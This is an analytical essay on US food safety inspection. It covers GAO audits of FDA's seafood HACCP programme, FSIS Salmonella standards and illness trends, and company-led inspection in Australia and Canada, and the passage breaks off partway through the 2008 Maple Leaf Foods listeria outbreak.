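A seafood processor must have a HACCP plan unless it decides that no hazards are reasonably likely to occur and the FDA inspector agrees. According to GAO's 2001 audit, processors did not have to write down their hazard analyses, and FDA did not review plans before processors used them.

Tuna that gets too warm can develop histamine, which causes scombroid poisoning, with nausea, sweating and headaches. Cooking does not destroy histamine, so the company has to keep the fish cold and record its temperature. An FDA inspector arrives unannounced, chooses one or two products, and reads the company's HACCP plan and records. The inspector also watches the work if the plant is processing a chosen product that day.

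Imports supplied more than half of the seafood Americans ate by 2001 and more than 90 percent by 2019. The rule makes importers responsible for checking that foreign processors follow HACCP. An importer can buy from a country whose safety system FDA has formally accepted as equivalent, but in 2001 FDA had no such agreement for fish. Otherwise the importer must keep a written product specification and take one of six further steps, such as inspecting the foreign plant regularly or filing a copy of the plant's HACCP plan with a written guarantee. Of 116 imported products with complete paperwork, 66 had a plan and guarantee on file, and 18 had importers who relied on regular inspections. According to GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2011), a senior FDA official said that a foreign processor could obtain a plan that had nothing to do with its own operation.

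### The 2001 audit

FDA did not know how many seafood companies it was supposed to inspect. It had about 3,600 on its list, but most did not have to register, so staff looked for others in newspapers and the telephone book. The HACCP rule exempted fishing vessels that only headed, gutted or froze their catch to preserve it. FDA listed 250 vessels that did enough processing to need HACCP, while an official in one district thought that 400 to 800 vessels there might be doing some processing.

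Even at plants on the list, inspectors often did not see the product they had chosen being processed. GAO drew a random sample of 97 product inspections from the three districts with the most seafood production, and estimated that in 48 percent of inspections the plant was not processing the chosen product that day. Inspectors were supposed to return under FDA's manual, but they generally did not, and district officials blamed a lack of staff. The complaint that paperwork had replaced observation is more accurate for seafood plants than for most meat plants.

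HACCP plans were also often missing or deficient. Of the 2,470 products inspected in 1999 that needed a plan, 542 had none and 1,080 had plans with serious deficiencies. FDA emphasised that the share of complete plans had risen from 31 percent in 1998 to 44 percent in 1999. The 1999 figure matches the remaining 848 products as a share of the 1,928 that had plans. As a share of all 2,470 products that needed a plan, they make up 34 percent.

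From its own sample, GAO estimated that inspectors had found at least one serious violation for 55 percent of products with HACCP plans. The table gives its estimates by type of violation. They have margins of error of 5 to 11 percentage points, and one product could have several violations.

| Serious violation | Share of products with a plan |
|---|---|
| Inadequate monitoring records | 31% |
| Inadequate critical limits | 23% |
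| Critical control points not properly identified | 21% |
| Monitoring not properly carried out | 21% |
| Inadequate procedures for corrective action | 21% |
| Hazards not properly identified | 16% |
| Inadequate written monitoring procedures | 16% |
| Inadequate corrective action | 12% |
| Inadequate records of corrective action | 9% |

Some of these faults could have made food unsafe. Nationally, 40 percent of plans for cooked, ready-to-eat seafood lacked adequate time and temperature limits, and without them *Listeria* can survive.

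FDA itself was responsible for one omission, methylmercury, which can damage the brains of young children. It told companies and inspectors not to treat methylmercury as a likely hazard, although its draft guidance had listed it for some species. Half of the 18 shark and swordfish samples FDA tested in 1998 and 1999 reached or exceeded its action level. FDA replied that most commercial fish contained very little methylmercury and that people seldom ate the worst species, which it was then advising pregnant women not to eat at all.

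FDA was slow to act on the violations it found. Its headquarters was supposed to approve a warning letter within 15 working days of a district's recommendation, but in 2000 it took an average of 73 days, partly because the districts often failed to cite serious deficiencies correctly in their drafts. Headquarters approved only 5 percent of the drafts as written.

Enforcement was weakest for imports. FDA tested less than 1 percent of seafood shipments in 1999, and importers had the required documents for only 27 percent of the products that FDA checked. Eight of the foreign plans on file covered species such as grouper and snapper, which can carry the nerve toxin ciguatoxin, but none identified the toxin as a hazard. FDA inspected 37 plants in four countries and sent 24 warning letters. About half of the letters got no reply, and FDA did nothing more until GAO raised the matter. It then put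 nine of the companies on an import alert, which lets port staff detain a company's products without examining them.

FDA generally accepted six of GAO's eight recommendations. It refused to extend HACCP to all vessels because inspecting the whole fleet would overwhelm it and crews might stop gutting fish at sea to avoid the rule, which would make the fish less safe. GAO agreed that these concerns had merit but noted that many exempt vessels carried high-risk fish such as tuna. FDA also rejected deadlines for agreements with other countries, saying that such agreements required a long exchange of data.

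### What improved, and what did not

Several of the domestic problems eased. GAO's record of its recommendations shows that in 2002 Congress required food companies to register, and that FDA cut the average approval time for warning letters to 20 days. FDA also told inspectors to plan visits for days when the plant was running. GAO judged some of the responses generously. It marked its recommendation on vessels as implemented because FDA had issued guidance on handling tuna and similar fish, even though FDA still refused to do what GAO had asked.

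Imports improved less. When GAO reviewed the subject again in 2004, importers had the right documents for an estimated 48 percent of products, and FDA was testing about 1.2 percent of shipments. But FDA had taken an average of 348 days to alert port staff to serious problems at six foreign companies. In some cases inspectors had recommended immediate detention, but FDA's policy was to send every such recommendation to headquarters first. FDA had also stopped treating equivalence agreements as a priority, arguing that they would add little safety because foreign plants already had to follow HACCP. GAO's panel of experts thought agreements with well-regulated countries would let FDA concentrate on the others. The panel's argument seems better, since FDA was inspecting about 100 of 13,000 foreign suppliers a year.

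By 2011 about half of imported seafood came from fish farms, where crowded fish often get infections that farmers treat with drugs. Residues of some of these drugs can cause cancer or antibiotic resistance. FDA's HACCP inspectors checked processors' records but generally did not visit the farms or the laboratories that tested the fish. In 2009 FDA tested about 0.1 percent of imported seafood products for drug residues.

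Chile and Vietnam illustrate the weakness of relying on companies' HACCP plans. In 2008 FDA found that three Chilean salmon plants had accepted fish treated with drugs it had not approved, and it put the plants on an import alert. It removed one after 14 days and the others within weeks, because they had revised their plans. GAO found that FDA had not reinspected any of the plants and could not produce documents showing what the plants had changed. The next year, FDA officials found the same drugs still in use in Chile, although not necessarily by those plants' suppliers. In Vietnam, plants' HACCP plans said that fish containing drugs the EU had not approved should go to another market. That market could have been the United States, so a company could follow its plan and still send contaminated fish to Americans.

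Like FDA, the EU required HACCP, but it also examined the exporting country's laws, farms and laboratories. When it found weaknesses in Indonesia's controls, it ordered tests on 20 percent of the country's farmed fish shipments to the EU. GAO recommended that FDA study this approach, but later closed that recommendation and the other two in the report as not implemented. By then FDA had recognised the food safety systems of New Zealand and Canada, but not those of the other leading seafood exporters.

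### Alerts lifted and letters left open

Import alerts give foreign companies a strong reason to fix problems, so FDA's requirements for lifting them matter. GAO's *Imported Seafood Safety* (2019) examined 274 decisions to remove companies or products from seven alerts. All seven alerts called for at least five shipments found clean by a private laboratory the company had hired, and FDA was supposed to check samples from at least one of the five. In 260 cases, FDA had taken no samples in the previous year. Thirty-two of the companies had failed an inspection badly enough to call for official action, and FDA lifted the alerts on 31 of them without a follow-up inspection.

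FDA said that companies' documents could often justify removing them from an import alert, and that it relied on later checks to confirm that they were still complying. But within a year of removal, it had sampled only 6 percent of the products and inspected 13 percent of the companies. FDA staff had also complained that some private laboratories sent untrained temporary workers to collect samples and did not choose the samples at random. GAO picked the seven alerts to cover a range of violations, so the percentages may not hold for the other 45, but in the cases it reviewed, FDA often removed companies based on their own evidence.

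Warning letters had the same problem. GAO's *Imported Seafood Safety* (2021) reviewed 167 letters that FDA sent to importers and foreign processors between 2014 and early 2019. FDA had based 125 of them on serious inspection findings and aimed to reinspect within six months. It met that goal for 14 letters, all sent to importers in the United States. FDA did not reinspect in time after any of the 63 letters to foreign plants, and officials admitted that in practice they applied the deadline only in the United States.

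By March 2020, 45 of the 167 letters were still unresolved, and more than half of those were over three years old. FDA had not reinspected these companies, confirmed that they had fixed the problem, or put them on an import alert. Sixteen had never replied. All 45 could keep sending seafood to the United States. FDA agreed with GAO's recommendations in both reports, including one to monitor whether it was meeting its own goals.

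### Missed inspection targets since 2018

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 requires FDA to inspect high-risk American food plants at least every three years and others at least every five. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, found that FDA missed these targets every year from 2018 to 2023. In 2019 it failed to visit about 7 percent of the high-risk plants that were due. The pandemic raised that share to 49 percent in 2021 and left a backlog. FDA inspected fewer plants than these figures suggest, because nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted were attempted visits to plants that had closed for the day or gone out of business.

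The gap was far wider abroad. FDA inspected an average of 917 foreign food plants a year against a target of 19,200, which officials called unrealistic. In 2023 FDA estimated that the best number of inspections was 4,695 a year. At an average of $38,700 each, these would cost about $182 million a year, roughly five times the cost of 917 inspections. In July 2024 FDA had 432 investigators for all food, nearly a quarter of whom were already eligible to retire. These figures cover every food FDA regulates, and only about one inspection in six concerned seafood.

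States carry out some of FDA's inspections under contract. FoodNavigator-USA's *GAO and senators slam FDA food inspection shortfalls* (2025) reported that four senators expected the inspection shortfall to worsen because FDA planned to cut funding for state and local food safety programmes. CFSI's *GAO Report* (2026), a seafood trade body's summary of GAO's next review, still listed missed inspection targets among FDA's failings. It also noted that companies now had until 2028 to comply with a rule meant to help trace contaminated food to its source.

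### Seafood and meat compared

The meat and seafood systems differ most in how often inspectors visit. A meat processing plant that runs one shift a day, 250 days a year, gets at least 250 visits a year, while in 2000 a seafood plant got about one. Between 2005 and 2010, the FDA inspected an average of 84 foreign seafood plants a year, about 0.5% of the roughly 17,000 in operation.

Suppose a plant operates 250 days a year and lets its tuna get too warm on one day in 20. A seafood inspector who visits once a year has a 5 percent chance of coming on such a day, while a daily inspector would be present for about 12 of them. The annual inspector's only evidence about the other 249 days is the company's temperature log. With so few visits, inspectors have to rely heavily on company records, and they will find it hard to detect a false log if they cannot compare it with what happens in the plant.

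Meat inspectors also have more power to stop sales than seafood inspectors do. They can halt a production line themselves or withhold the mark that meat needs before sale. Seafood needs no such mark, so it goes on sale unless FDA intervenes, usually by sending a letter and then going to court. The 2011 act also let FDA suspend a plant's registration. FDA's closest equivalent to the meat system is the import alert, which keeps a company's products out of the country until the importer shows that they comply. However, FDA often lifted alerts on weak evidence.

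In seafood, FDA missed some violations and failed to act on others it knew about. It could not find problems at companies it did not know existed or in work its inspectors did not see. But when its inspectors read a HACCP plan, they found serious faults more than half the time, whereas inspectors at most meat and poultry plants, who were there every day, had recorded no HACCP violations in 2001. The two findings measure different things, but they suggest that daily presence does not make an inspector good at judging a plan. Both agencies were slow to penalise known violators. More visits would have helped FDA find violations, but the meat audits give little reason to think that FDA would then have acted on them.

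The comparison cannot show which system makes food safer. In 1997, outbreaks with a confirmed source made 108 people ill from seafood, 619 from meat and 353 from poultry. Americans ate about eight times as much meat as seafood and six times as much poultry, so seafood caused roughly 1.4 times as many of these illnesses per pound as meat and 1.8 times as many as poultry. But doctors recognise scombroid poisoning more easily than an ordinary stomach upset, and some of the fish came from recreational anglers. The figures also come from the year the seafood rule took effect, before any meat plant had to comply with HACCP, so they cannot be used to judge either rule.

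An inspector in the plant would also be less useful against some seafood hazards. Ciguatoxin builds up in living reef fish, drug residues come from fish farms, and histamine can form on the boat. For these hazards, tests and controls at the source matter more than watching the processing line.

Catfish allows a closer comparison, because responsibility for imported catfish passed from FDA to USDA's meat inspectors in April 2016. Comparing drug residues before and after the change would keep the species the same, but it would mainly test USDA's checks on exporting countries and their shipments, not the effect of having an inspector in the plant.

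## Contamination and illness after the 1996 rule

A plant can break rules without making anyone ill, so the audits can't be used to determine whether HACCP made food less safe. Two long records are better evidence. FSIS has tested raw meat and poultry for *Salmonella* under the HACCP rule since 1998, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has tracked foodborne infections in parts of the country since 1996. Neither record supports the strong claim that HACCP made food less safe, but they also justify less credit for HACCP than USDA has sometimes claimed.

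### Twelve positives in 51 samples

The 1996 rule set the *Salmonella* limit for broilers at 20 percent, the national average before HACCP. FSIS took 51 samples from a plant, and the plant passed if no more than 12 were positive. Twelve out of 51 is 23.5 percent, slightly above the limit. FSIS allowed this margin to keep plants from failing through bad luck, and chose the numbers so that a plant with a true rate of exactly 20 percent would pass about 80 percent of the time.

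The table extends this calculation to other plants. It uses the binomial distribution, which assumes that every sample has the same chance of testing positive. The last column also assumes that the plant changes nothing between sets.

| Share of the plant's birds with *Salmonella* | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | Almost none |
| 20% | 79% | About 1% |
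| 30% | 20% | About 50% |
| 40% | About 1% | Over 95% |

A plant with a 30 percent contamination rate, 1.5 times the national average, still passed about one set of samples in five. Under the original rule, it had only an even chance of losing its inspection service after three sets, which would take 153 production days at one sample a day. FSIS could also skip the follow-up tests if a plant failed narrowly and then took corrective action. Some leniency was unavoidable with so few samples, because a stricter cut-off would have failed more plants that met the standard.

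The high limit was a bigger weakness. By 1998–2000, 10.2 percent of broiler samples were positive for Salmonella, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Salmonella declines since HACCP implementation* (2001). An average plant was by then almost certain to pass, so the standard gave it no reason to improve further. In July 2011, after a new survey put the national rate at 7.5 percent, FSIS lowered the broiler limit to five positives in 51 samples, or 9.8 percent, which is still in force.

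The USDA never lowered its *Salmonella* limit for ground beef, which allows five positives in 53 samples. It set that limit when 7.5 percent of ground beef had *Salmonella*. By 2014 the rate was 1.6 percent, and a plant with three times that rate would pass about 96 percent of the time.

### Broilers, ground beef and pigs

The figures below are the share of samples with *Salmonella*. They come from FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella and Campylobacter Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry* (2021), which covers 1998 to 2014. The report combines the first six years because FSIS had no reliable annual data for them.

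| Period | Broilers | Ground beef | Pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey before HACCP | 20.0% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 1998–2003 | 11.2% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| 2004 | 13.5% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 2005 | 16.3% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 2006 | 11.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2007 | 8.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 2008 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 2010 | 6.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 2011 | 6.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 2012 | 4.3% | 1.9% | – |
| 2014 | 3.8% | 1.6% | – |

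Contamination rates for all three products stayed below their old levels in every year. If HACCP had made raw meat dirtier, at least one product should have exceeded its old rate.

HACCP plans did not stop the *Salmonella* rate in broilers from rising, however. It went from 10.2 percent in 1998–2000 to 16.3 percent in 2005, while every plant was working under a plan. The rate at large plants alone rose from 9.9 percent in 1998–2003 to 14.7 percent in 2005, so the later entry of small plants, which had more *Salmonella*, cannot explain all of the increase.

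The *Supreme Beef* ruling of 2001 took away FSIS's automatic penalty for failing the *Salmonella* tests. The timing is consistent with the ruling having worsened contamination in broilers, but not in ground beef, the product in the case, whose rate fell to its lowest level in 2005. Beef companies were then under heavy pressure over *E. coli* O157:H7, and measures against it tend to work against *Salmonella* too, so the ruling may still have mattered where no such pressure existed.

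In February 2006 FSIS announced that it would begin posting results every quarter, testing weaker plants more often and sorting all plants into three categories. A plant reached Category 1 if its positives were no more than half the allowed number in each of its last two sets. A plant that had failed its latest set went into Category 3. In 2008 the agency began publishing the names of broiler plants with weaker results. By the end of 2014, 88 percent of broiler plants were in Category 1.

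FSIS has argued that publishing results gives companies an incentive to improve, partly because firms that buy chicken for further processing can use the information. The incentive is plausible, but broiler contamination had already fallen to 8.5 percent in 2007, before FSIS named any plant. Companies may have been responding to the prospect of publication, or to the extra testing that began at the same time. In either case, contamination fell after the government changed what it did with its results, and companies had been writing their own plans throughout.

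Publication also depends on the agency getting the results right. In December 2025, FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2025) disclosed that the agency had miscalculated some categories for periods ending between June and October. FSIS took the August and September postings off its website until it could correct them.

### Breaks in the *Salmonella* series

FSIS warns against comparing results from before and after 2006. Until then, the published figures came from plants chosen at random, and FSIS aimed to test each plant at least once a year. From mid-2006, the figures included every set of tests, even follow-up tests at plants that had failed, and FSIS chose plants partly because they had produced many positive results.

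Both changes should have pushed the measured rate up, but for broilers it fell by almost half in two years. The fall was probably real, and the table may understate it. The change in the mix of plants also suggests that the table understates the fall. Very small plants supplied 3 percent of the broiler samples in 2005 and 11 percent in 2014, when 17 percent of their samples were positive. With the 2005 mix, the overall rate for 2014 would have been 2.4 percent instead of 3.8. At large plants, which produce most of the country's chicken, the rate fell from 14.7 to 1.1 percent.

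A problem with the laboratory method may have made the fall in *Salmonella* look larger than it was. An inspector tests a bird by rinsing it in a bag of liquid and sending some of the liquid to a laboratory. Plants were using more antimicrobial chemicals, and any left on the bird could keep killing bacteria in the sample on the way there. Before FSIS switched to a rinse that neutralises these chemicals in July 2016, some samples may therefore have tested negative even though the bird carried live *Salmonella* when it left the chiller. Nobody can say how much of the fall this explains.

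FSIS ended its routine testing of pig carcasses in 2011, and the 78 samples it collected in 2012 only completed sets that had already begun. That year's rate of 1.3 percent came from a single positive carcass.

Even in the years with consistent methods, the programme did not survey what Americans ate. CIDRAP's *USDA finding Salmonella less often in meat* reported FSIS's caution that it had designed the tests to track individual plants and that they might not reflect the true national rate. Each sample counted equally, whether it came from a very small plant or one that slaughtered a million birds a week. CIDRAP's *USDA says Salmonella in meat and poultry is declining* reported Salmonella rates of 34.7 percent for very small broiler plants and 9.2 percent for large ones in results through 2001.

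### Infections since 1996

CDC's surveillance network, FoodNet, counts laboratory-diagnosed infections in ten areas that together have roughly 15 percent of the US population. Its staff contact the laboratories directly instead of waiting for reports. The table gives the trends from CDC's reports on 2010 and 2023, which used different baselines.

| Infection | 2010 compared with 1996–98 | 2023 compared with 2016–18 |
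|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* O157:H7 | Down 44% | Up (all *E. coli* that make Shiga toxin) |
| *Listeria* | Down 38% | Stable |
| *Campylobacter* | Down 27% | Up |
| *Salmonella* | No significant change | Stable |

Three of the four infections became much less common in the first 14 years. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the new system made food more dangerous overall, but the system was not necessarily responsible for the decline. *Campylobacter* infections had already fallen by a quarter before FSIS first set a limit for the bacterium in July 2011. *Salmonella* infections did not decline, although FSIS had chosen that bacterium for its standards.

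The government had expected much more improvement. Its national health targets were 6.8 *Salmonella* infections per 100,000 people by 2010 and an easier 11.4 by 2020, and the country missed both. FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* put the average for 2010 to 2017 at 15.8.

In 2011, critics of the stricter *Salmonella* limit for broilers argued that it would do no good. As WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* recounts, they pointed out that contamination had fallen by about 60 percent since HACCP began, with no change in the rate of human illness. FSIS replied that more illness from one food could hide a decline in illness from another. The arithmetic supports that reply. USDA has estimated that chicken and turkey cause about 23 percent of foodborne *Salmonella* illnesses. Halving the number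 caused by poultry would reduce the total by 11.5 percent, and a 15 percent rise in illnesses from other foods would cancel that out.

Another explanation is that FSIS's test records only whether *Salmonella* is present, while the risk also depends on how many cells there are and which type. *Salmonella* has more than 2,000 serotypes, or strains distinguished by their surface molecules. Kentucky, one of the most common on American chicken, seldom makes people ill, while Enteritidis often does. In 2014 FSIS found Enteritidis on 0.50 percent of broiler samples, almost unchanged from 0.52 percent the year before. A plant could lower its overall *Salmonella* rate by removing mostly harmless strains without reducing the dangerous ones.

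Outbreak data are somewhat worse for meat. *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* divided 1998 to 2018 into four periods. The number of *Salmonella* outbreaks from meat and poultry did not rise, but the illnesses in those outbreaks rose by a median of 318 a year between the first period and the last, with a large uncertainty range of 69 to 665. Outbreaks from eggs fell steadily over the same years, by about ten a year, so it was possible to reduce one source of *Salmonella*.

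These figures do not show that meat became more dangerous, because health departments also got much better at linking scattered cases during this period, and a case counts as part of an outbreak only if someone links it to others. GAO, citing CDC, reported that about 95 percent of foodborne illnesses happen outside recognised outbreaks.

These trends will be harder to follow in future. In July 2025 CDC cut the list of infections that FoodNet sites must track from eight to two, *Salmonella* and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*. Sites may keep tracking the other six, and CDC still receives reports of *Listeria* and *Campylobacter* cases through other systems, but those systems rely more on passive reporting. Dropping the *Campylobacter* requirement matters most for judging poultry inspection, because chicken is one of the main sources of that infection.

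### Other changes in the same years

The fall in *E. coli* O157:H7 is the most encouraging result in the record, but an earlier policy is a strong alternative explanation to HACCP. In 1994, two years before the HACCP rule, USDA declared that raw ground beef containing the bacterium was adulterated and began testing for it. The declaration made it illegal to sell such beef, whatever the company's HACCP plan contained.

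HACCP and the ban on E. coli O157:H7 worked together in at least one case. After FSIS ordered beef companies to reassess their HACCP plans for the bacterium, the share of the agency's ground beef samples that tested positive fell from about 0.8 percent in 2002 to about 0.2 percent in 2004. HACCP provided the plan to reassess, but it had been compulsory for years without producing such a fall. The government's order and the ban, which made a positive test expensive, seem to have caused the drop.

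Companies were also installing new equipment. Beef plants began to treat carcasses with steam, hot water and acid, and poultry plants used more antimicrobial chemicals in their rinses and chillers. This was partly because HACCP gave plants a reason to look for such treatments, but some plants had started before the rule applied to them. Large buyers also made demands of their suppliers. Jack in the Box required beef testing after its 1993 outbreak, and other chains followed. A supplier that failed could lose its biggest customer, which was a faster penalty than any FSIS could impose.

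Changes in diagnostic testing also distort the illness figures. Since the early 2010s, many laboratories have stopped growing bacteria from patients' stool and instead use rapid tests that detect bacterial genes or proteins. Doctors order the rapid tests more readily, and the tests find infections that the old method missed. Some of the recent rise in reported *Campylobacter* and *E. coli* infections is therefore due to increased diagnosis.

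A good comparison group could have dealt with many of these problems. FSIS phased in HACCP by plant size, so for two years some plants had it and others did not. FSIS had also planned to take about 250 samples at each slaughter plant in the year before the standards applied. The staggered rollout and the earlier samples would have allowed the same kind of comparison that FSIS later passed up when plants converted to NPIS. But the published series starts in 1998, and USDA reported that its first year covers only 204 large plants. The only earlier figure is a national average.

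### Estimates of the effect

The most quoted estimate is by Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, two FSIS analysts. Earlier work had found that *Salmonella* on broilers fell by more than half, and they concluded that this had prevented illness, as Food Safety News' *HACCP credited for reducing Salmonella cases from chicken* (2012) reported. Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction* gives their estimate that contamination fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2000, and that broilers caused 190,000 fewer illnesses in 2000 than in 1995.

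The estimate of 190,000 fewer illnesses had to be inferred from contamination, because most people with *Salmonella* never see a doctor, and for most of those who do, nobody identifies the food responsible. It therefore depends on how closely illness follows the share of birds that test positive, and the evidence on serotypes and quantities is a reason to doubt that it follows closely. It also counts the whole change between two dates, whether or not the rule caused it.

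The end date, 2000, is also favourable. A 56 percent fall from a rate of 20 percent gives about 9 percent in that year. By 2005 the measured rate had risen to 16.3 percent, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement. If illness follows contamination, most of the benefit was gone within five years and returned only after FSIS changed its testing. The estimate is reasonable evidence that chicken became safer in the late 1990s, but much weaker evidence that HACCP was the cause.

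The improvement is no evidence for having companies sort the birds, because government inspectors were still sorting them at nearly every chicken plant in 2000. It happened under HACCP plans and traditional inspection together, the combination most of the inspectors in *The Jungle 2000* had wanted.

The 2011 tightening of the broiler standard is a narrower test, because the limit changed while the HACCP requirement stayed the same. *Salmonella* rates fell after the change in only one group of plants, though the gap between the best and worst performers narrowed sharply. This is roughly what one would expect from the statistics of the standard, since a limit puts pressure on plants in danger of failing it and very little on the rest.

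FDA's 2001 HACCP rule for juice seems to have had a clearer effect. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used outbreak records from before and after the rule and found that it reduced illness from juice. But the juice rule, unlike the meat rule, requires processors to reduce the most resistant relevant germ 100,000-fold, and this difference probably matters more than the shared name. Pasteurisation can achieve that reduction, but raw chicken has no equivalent step, since anything that reliably killed the bacteria would also cook the bird. The juice result is therefore good evidence for HACCP plans that must meet a demanding target set by the government, but little evidence about plans without one.

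### The proposal that FSIS withdrew

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to treat raw poultry as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if it contained certain levels and serotypes of *Salmonella*. The proposal covered chicken carcasses, chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the level as 10 colony-forming units per gram. The proposal would have corrected the two main faults of the existing standard, which ignores the number and type of bacteria and lets the sampled chicken be sold whatever the test result.

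The proposal would also have required every poultry slaughter plant to sample birds early in processing and again after chilling, so that the difference showed how much the plant had reduced contamination. Plants would have analysed their results statistically and sent them to FSIS electronically, whereas inspectors currently have to find such results in the plant's records.

FSIS had also considered a limit for flocks arriving at the plant. It dropped the idea because research did not yet support a particular threshold and small producers said the burden would overwhelm them.

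The agency received 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were unique letters and most of the rest came from organised campaigns. Commenters disputed its legal authority, the choice of levels and serotypes, the science and the cost to small companies. On April 25, 2025, FSIS withdrew the whole proposal. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, the agency said only that the comments had "raised several important issues that warrant further consideration", and did not identify which objections it found persuasive.

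The withdrawal did more damage because FSIS had put other standards aside to work on the proposal. In January 2025, three months before the withdrawal, GAO reported that the agency had not finalised any new or updated pathogen standard since 2018. FSIS had proposed new limits for *Salmonella* in ground beef and for *Campylobacter* in ground chicken and turkey in 2019, and for *Salmonella* in pork in 2022, then paused all of them to concentrate on poultry. Pork chops, ground pork and turkey parts had no *Salmonella* standard. FSIS officials could not confirm that anyone had assessed whether the pause left gaps in oversight.

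Consumer groups told GAO that, without standards, companies had no clear direction and FSIS had no objective way to judge them. FSIS had made the same argument in 1996.

GAO also found that plant standards can do only so much, because animals often pick up the bacteria on the farm, where FSIS has no jurisdiction. FSIS's agreement with USDA's animal health service did not specify who should deal with which pathogens. GAO still lists all five of its recommendations as open. USDA has agreed to write a plan for which products to address first, but it rejects a *Campylobacter* standard for turkey parts because they are a small share of the market and not a primary source of illness.

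FSIS had adopted one stricter measure. In 2024 it declared breaded stuffed chicken, which looks cooked but is raw inside, adulterated if it contained at least one colony-forming unit of *Salmonella* per gram. Testing was due to start in May 2025, but the agency postponed it to November and then announced a further delay in December (FSIS, 2025).

### Volunteers again

The main replacement for the withdrawn proposal so far is a voluntary pilot that FSIS announced on June 26, 2026. According to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies in Raw Poultry* (2026), a poultry plant can join either by measuring the amount of *Salmonella* at several points along its process, a method known as biomapping, or by adding a critical control point for *Salmonella* to its HACCP plan, with evidence that the control works. The 1996 rule never required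 poultry plants to have a critical control point for *Salmonella*.

In return, FSIS will judge the plant on as little as its last 13 weeks of results instead of the last 52. A shorter window lets both sides notice a change sooner, and a plant's bad results stop counting sooner after it fixes a problem, but chance also affects the outcome more. Suppose FSIS takes one sample a week from a plant where 5 percent of birds have *Salmonella*, which is below the 9.8 percent limit. Over 52 weeks the plant has about a 4 percent chance of exceeding the limit by chance alone, but over 13 weeks, when two positives are enough, the probability is about 14 percent. FSIS says the window can lengthen to as much as 52 weeks, which would reduce the problem.

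Plants that choose biomapping can also ask to do less of the routine sampling that regulations require before and after chilling. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) specifies that they must count the bacteria in every biomapping sample, so the agency may get fewer routine results but more informative ones. This fits a broader plan that Mindy Brashears, USDA's under secretary for food safety, outlined in August. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* describes the plan as a move towards measuring how much Salmonella is present and concentrating on the most dangerous serotypes.

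Bill Marler, a lawyer who has represented food poisoning victims since the Jack in the Box outbreak, criticized the pilot in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, writing, "This one measures. It does not decide." His description is accurate, since no level of *Salmonella* that a plant finds will by itself make raw chicken illegal to sell. Measuring first would be easier to defend if FSIS had committed to a date or a threshold for deciding. It has said only that the data could inform future changes to its regulations, and the data will come from plants that volunteered, as in the pilot on company sorting.

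## Company-led inspection in Canada and Australia

Australia and Canada also let company employees take over sorting in the 1990s, but they required more of the companies than the United States did. GAO studied both programmes for its 2001 review of the US pilot and thought USDA would need some of their features if it adopted company sorting nationwide. Canada later had two serious outbreaks, and the inquiries that followed explain in unusual detail how company-run controls can fail.

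### Licences, tests and control plants

The US pilot left the training of sorters to the companies. But Australian sorters at export plants had to complete about 600 hours of classroom training (15 weeks full-time), pass examinations and get a state licence.

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) wrote the course for Canada's poultry sorters, modelling it on the training for its own inspectors. Sorters had to judge 20 carcasses and their organs correctly, find defects on a fast-moving line, and pass three 15-minute tests. For the next four weeks, the sorters took a weekly test, and government inspectors backed them up on the line. After that, sorters took periodic retests, and anyone who failed one lost accreditation.

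Canadian plants entered the programme in phases and had to pass an audit before each new phase. A plant that later failed to meet the national standards lost its licence for the new system and had to return to traditional inspection or to an older programme in which companies did only part of the sorting. By contrast, FSIS did not remove any plant from its pilot.

Both countries also required statistical process control, which distinguishes a real change in a process from the ordinary variation between samples. Suppose a plant usually has defects on 2 percent of its birds and checks 200 birds a shift. It will find four defective birds on average, but the number will vary by chance. A common control limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 4 + 3√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 9.9. Ten defective birds in one shift would suggest that something had changed. So would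 a long run of shifts with six or seven, even though each count is below the limit.

Australia's trial of company sorting was better designed than the US pilot. From early 1992, three plants that sold meat within Australia developed systems in which their own staff replaced government inspectors. The Australian Quarantine and Inspection Service paired each plant with a similar one nearby that kept traditional inspection. The US pilot had no such control group. In the Australian trial, a change of season would have affected both plants in a pair. The service reported that the three plants did at least as well as their controls, and a panel that included representatives of the meat inspectors' union endorsed the findings. But the service was judging its own trial, and with only three pairs, the trial could detect only a large difference.

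Canada's evidence was weaker. CFIA began its pilot at four chicken plants in September 1997 and told GAO that carcass defects there were falling. But all four plants had already been using the older programme, under which company employees did some of the sorting. The comparison therefore cannot show how the new system performed against one in which government inspectors did all the sorting.

The two outbreaks are evidence about companies' own HACCP controls and the government's checks on them, but they are not evidence about company sorting of poultry either, since one involved sliced meat and the other beef. In both cases the company had collected test results that could have warned it but had not analysed them properly.

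### Maple Leaf Foods, 2008

In 2008, *Listeria* in sliced meat from a Maple Leaf Foods plant on Bartor Road in Toronto made 57 people ill, and 22 of them died. Almost 80 percent of those infected lived in care homes or had been in hospitals that served the meat. In January 2009 the government appointed Sheila Weatherill to investigate, and she published her findings that July as the Listeriosis Investigative Review.

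The plant had a good reputation. It had adopted HACCP in 1999, six years before Canada made it compulsory, and it tested its equipment for *Listeria* more thoroughly than the government recommended. From the summer of 2007, those tests repeatedly found the bacteria on the same production lines, often every two or three weeks. Each time, staff cleaned the area and tested again. When the new result was negative, they assumed they had solved the problem.

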